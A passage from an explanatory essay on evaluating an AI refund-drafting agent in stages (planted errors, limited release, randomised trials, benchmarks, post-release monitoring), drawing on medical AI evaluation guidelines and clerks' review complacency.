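The agent's drafts were as good as before, but clerks working at their normal pace spent 3 minutes on each instead of 4 and rejected only 20 percent. They let through 60 percent of the wrong refunds, or about 25 per 1,000. Clerks saved more time than forecast because they checked less. The time saved was worth $2,850 per 1,000 complaints, but the 15 extra wrong refunds cost $3,750. If results vary between clerks as in the earlier design-effect example (ρ = 0.01), the confidence interval for the extra wrong refunds is about 7 to 23 per 1,000, entirely above the five the shop allowed.

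The approval stage had used six volunteers who knew they were part of a test. Planting 200 errors among 5,000 drafts had also roughly doubled the number of mistakes they saw, which may have kept them alert. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) note in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* that users' trust in a system changes with experience, and that knowing how it changes helps researchers decide when to start collecting data for a comparative trial. A longer approval stage with ordinary clerks and fewer planted errors might have revealed the problem earlier.

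The shop changes the review screen to show the original payment and the relevant refund rule beside each proposed refund. Managers also stop rewarding clerks for speed alone. Since the model is the same, the shop repeats only the last two stages. In the second limited release, clerks catch 75 percent of planted errors, 11 wrong refunds per 1,000 get through, customers reopen 9 percent of cases, and the average time is 9 minutes.

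This result justifies wider release only with human approval, because all 42 wrong refunds per 1,000 would go out if the agent issued refunds by itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI in gallbladder surgery, recommends stronger evidence the closer an AI output comes to an irreversible surgical action. A wrong refund does far less harm than a cut bile duct, but the shop may never get the money back, so it should test automatic refunds in a separate trial, starting with small amounts.

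### How much of this order is established practice?

Medical researchers have recommended similar stages for years. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) proposed phases modelled on trials of drugs and medical devices. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into safety, efficacy, effectiveness and monitoring. The gallbladder review follows an order close to the shop's, starting with tests of a fixed model on outside data, then silent use, then small live studies, and finally comparative trials and monitoring. For a limited release, *A comprehensive overview of barriers and strategies for AI implementation in healthcare* suggests starting with one service or unit and using standard care as the control.

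DECIDE-AI, a guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers the small live stage, which corresponds to the live test with the shop's six clerks. They compare this stage to the first two phases of drug testing, which come before large trials of whether a treatment works. A control group is optional because these studies are usually too small to establish a benefit. Developers may also keep improving the system, whereas changes during a comparative trial are questionable unless the protocol allows for them. The guideline drew on 151 experts from 18 countries, but it sets out what researchers should report, so a study can follow it and still be unsound.

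There is much less agreement on what counts as a pass. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks. Of the 44 assessed for validation, 39 were meant for research and only four for judging clinical usefulness. None met the review's full criteria for validation and performance, and human oversight was the least covered of ten ethical principles. The criteria were demanding, and many of the frameworks are reporting checklists that were not meant to meet them. But López Medina notes that many of these proposals have not been tried in routine care. The order of the stages is therefore common advice in medicine, though there is little evidence that it leads to better decisions. The shop also has to justify its own numerical limits for a pass.

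*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* allows low-risk models to skip from a feasibility study straight to monitored use if their performance is stable and they have passed outside tests. At the shop, an agent that only sorts complaints by product might qualify.

### Benchmarks as a filter

Reiter, in *AI for Healthcare*, argues that benchmarks can filter out really bad approaches but cannot identify good ones. The shop's formula shows why this is plausible. If an agent drafts 200 wrong refunds per 1,000 complaints, clerks would have to catch 92.5 percent of them to stay within the limit of 15, which is unlikely. If it drafts only 20, the result still depends on the clerks, because 12 get through if they catch 40 percent and 16 if they catch 20 percent. An offline test can therefore rule out the first agent without establishing that the second is good enough. With ten candidates,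 a day of offline testing might rule out seven and save months of trials.

Ruling out a system is safe only if the benchmark is sound. As the faulty coding tests showed, a grader can reject good work, so someone should read a sample of the failures before the shop drops a candidate. The shop can also make the benchmark stricter with little extra work. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed medical exam questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". Leading models' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third. The shop could similarly remove order numbers from stored complaints or add irrelevant details, then check whether the agent still proposes the right refund.

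Reiter also points to AI scribes. A 2022 study found that a scribe based on a much older model cut report-writing time by 9 percent, and the best scribe in the later trial by Lukac and colleagues cut it by 9.5 percent. The similar results fit Reiter's explanation that doctors still have to check every note, but two studies in different settings can't rule out that better models save more time. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review of tools in use, found limited and inconsistent effects that rarely reached patients, though many of the studies had a high risk of bias.

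Reiter's claim is convincing for any system whose value depends on what people do with its output. Benchmarks are still useful for deciding which of several acceptable candidates to try first. After several trials, an organisation could check whether its offline scores had predicted the results, and rely more on those scores if they had.

### Are trials too slow?

The most common objection to this sequence is that the model will be out of date before the trial ends. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* says a randomised trial typically takes at least a year, by which time its result may no longer be relevant. Handler concedes that newer models have replaced many of those in the 2025 studies covered by a Stanford–Harvard report on clinical AI.

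One reply is to run shorter trials. The shop needed four weeks, plus two more to see which cases customers reopened. But how short a trial can be depends on the size of the effect it needs to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in wrong refunds from 10 to 25 per 1,000, the auditors must check about 1,200 complaints in each group. To detect a rise from 10 to 12, they must check about 43,000 in each group. Differences between clerks increase both numbers. Short trials can therefore catch large problems but miss small ones and ones that develop slowly, such as growing complacency.

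#### Continuous randomisation

The shop can also keep randomising after release. If it chooses six of its 60 clerks at random each month to work without the agent, it always has a current baseline. When a new model arrives, 20 randomly chosen clerks can switch to it while the others keep the old one. Medical researchers call a similar design an adaptive platform trial. A single protocol sets the rules in advance for adding and dropping versions, so each update doesn't need a new trial design.

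The shop must compare clerks who worked in the same weeks, because complaints just after Christmas may differ from those in March. Continuous randomisation also uses clerks' time that the agent could save. If clerks handle 1,000 complaints a week without the agent, and it would have saved 4.2 minutes on each, they spend an extra 70 hours a week.

#### Retesting only what an update changes

| Change | What to repeat |
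|---|---|
| New wording in the greeting | Offline test |
| New review screen | Planted errors and limited release |
| New model | Offline test, a week of shadow mode, planted errors, then a randomised comparison with the old model |
| Permission to issue small refunds | Limited release |
| Complaints in a new language | All stages |

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* recommends agreeing in advance which changes count as minor. In its example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, engineers may adjust the risk scores after a seven-day silent test but may not redesign the model during the trial. It adds that its framework is insufficient for language models, whose answers to the same question can vary. Replacing a language model is hard to call a minor change, because it could alter every draft the shop's clerks see.

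More errors can get through with a better model if clerks check its drafts less carefully, as in the earlier example of an old and a new model. Repeating only the offline test would not reveal this.

### Monitoring after release

The agent's accuracy and its benefit can change independently. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that a model can remain accurate but stop being useful because clinicians no longer act on its alerts. Accuracy can also fall without the benefit disappearing, since clinicians may learn to ignore predictions that have become unreliable. An organisation therefore has to monitor outcomes as well as the model. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends tracking technical performance, effects on patients and how staff use the system, including how often doctors override it.

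An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the shop's clerks used to reject 30 percent of drafts and now reject 15 percent, either the drafts have improved or the clerks are checking less. Planted errors can help show which. If the clerks catch the same share of them as before, that suggests the drafts are better, whereas a falling share suggests weaker review.

Clerks who still work without the agent provide a similar check. If the share of cases reopened rises from 9 to 12 percent in December among clerks with the agent, and from 8 to 11 percent among those without it, late deliveries are a more likely cause than the agent.

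Chance will also produce some alarms. If the true rate stays at 10 wrong refunds per 1,000, a monthly audit of 1,000 complaints will still find more than 15 about one month in 20. Over a year, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 45 percent. So after a single bad month, the shop should run a larger audit before paying for a new trial.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* proposes three levels of response, which the shop could adapt:

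- If accuracy drifts within the agreed limits and outcomes don't change, keep monitoring.
- If performance falls in a way that could harm people, pause the system for those affected, repair it and run a new trial. The shop could return complaints about one product to manual handling while the agent drafts the rest.
- If there is a major failure, or the work itself changes, pause the whole system and test its effect again. In medicine, a new definition of a disease could have this effect. At the shop, it could be a new refund policy, because the stored complaints would then have the wrong answers and the earlier trial would have measured how well clerks applied rules that no longer exist.
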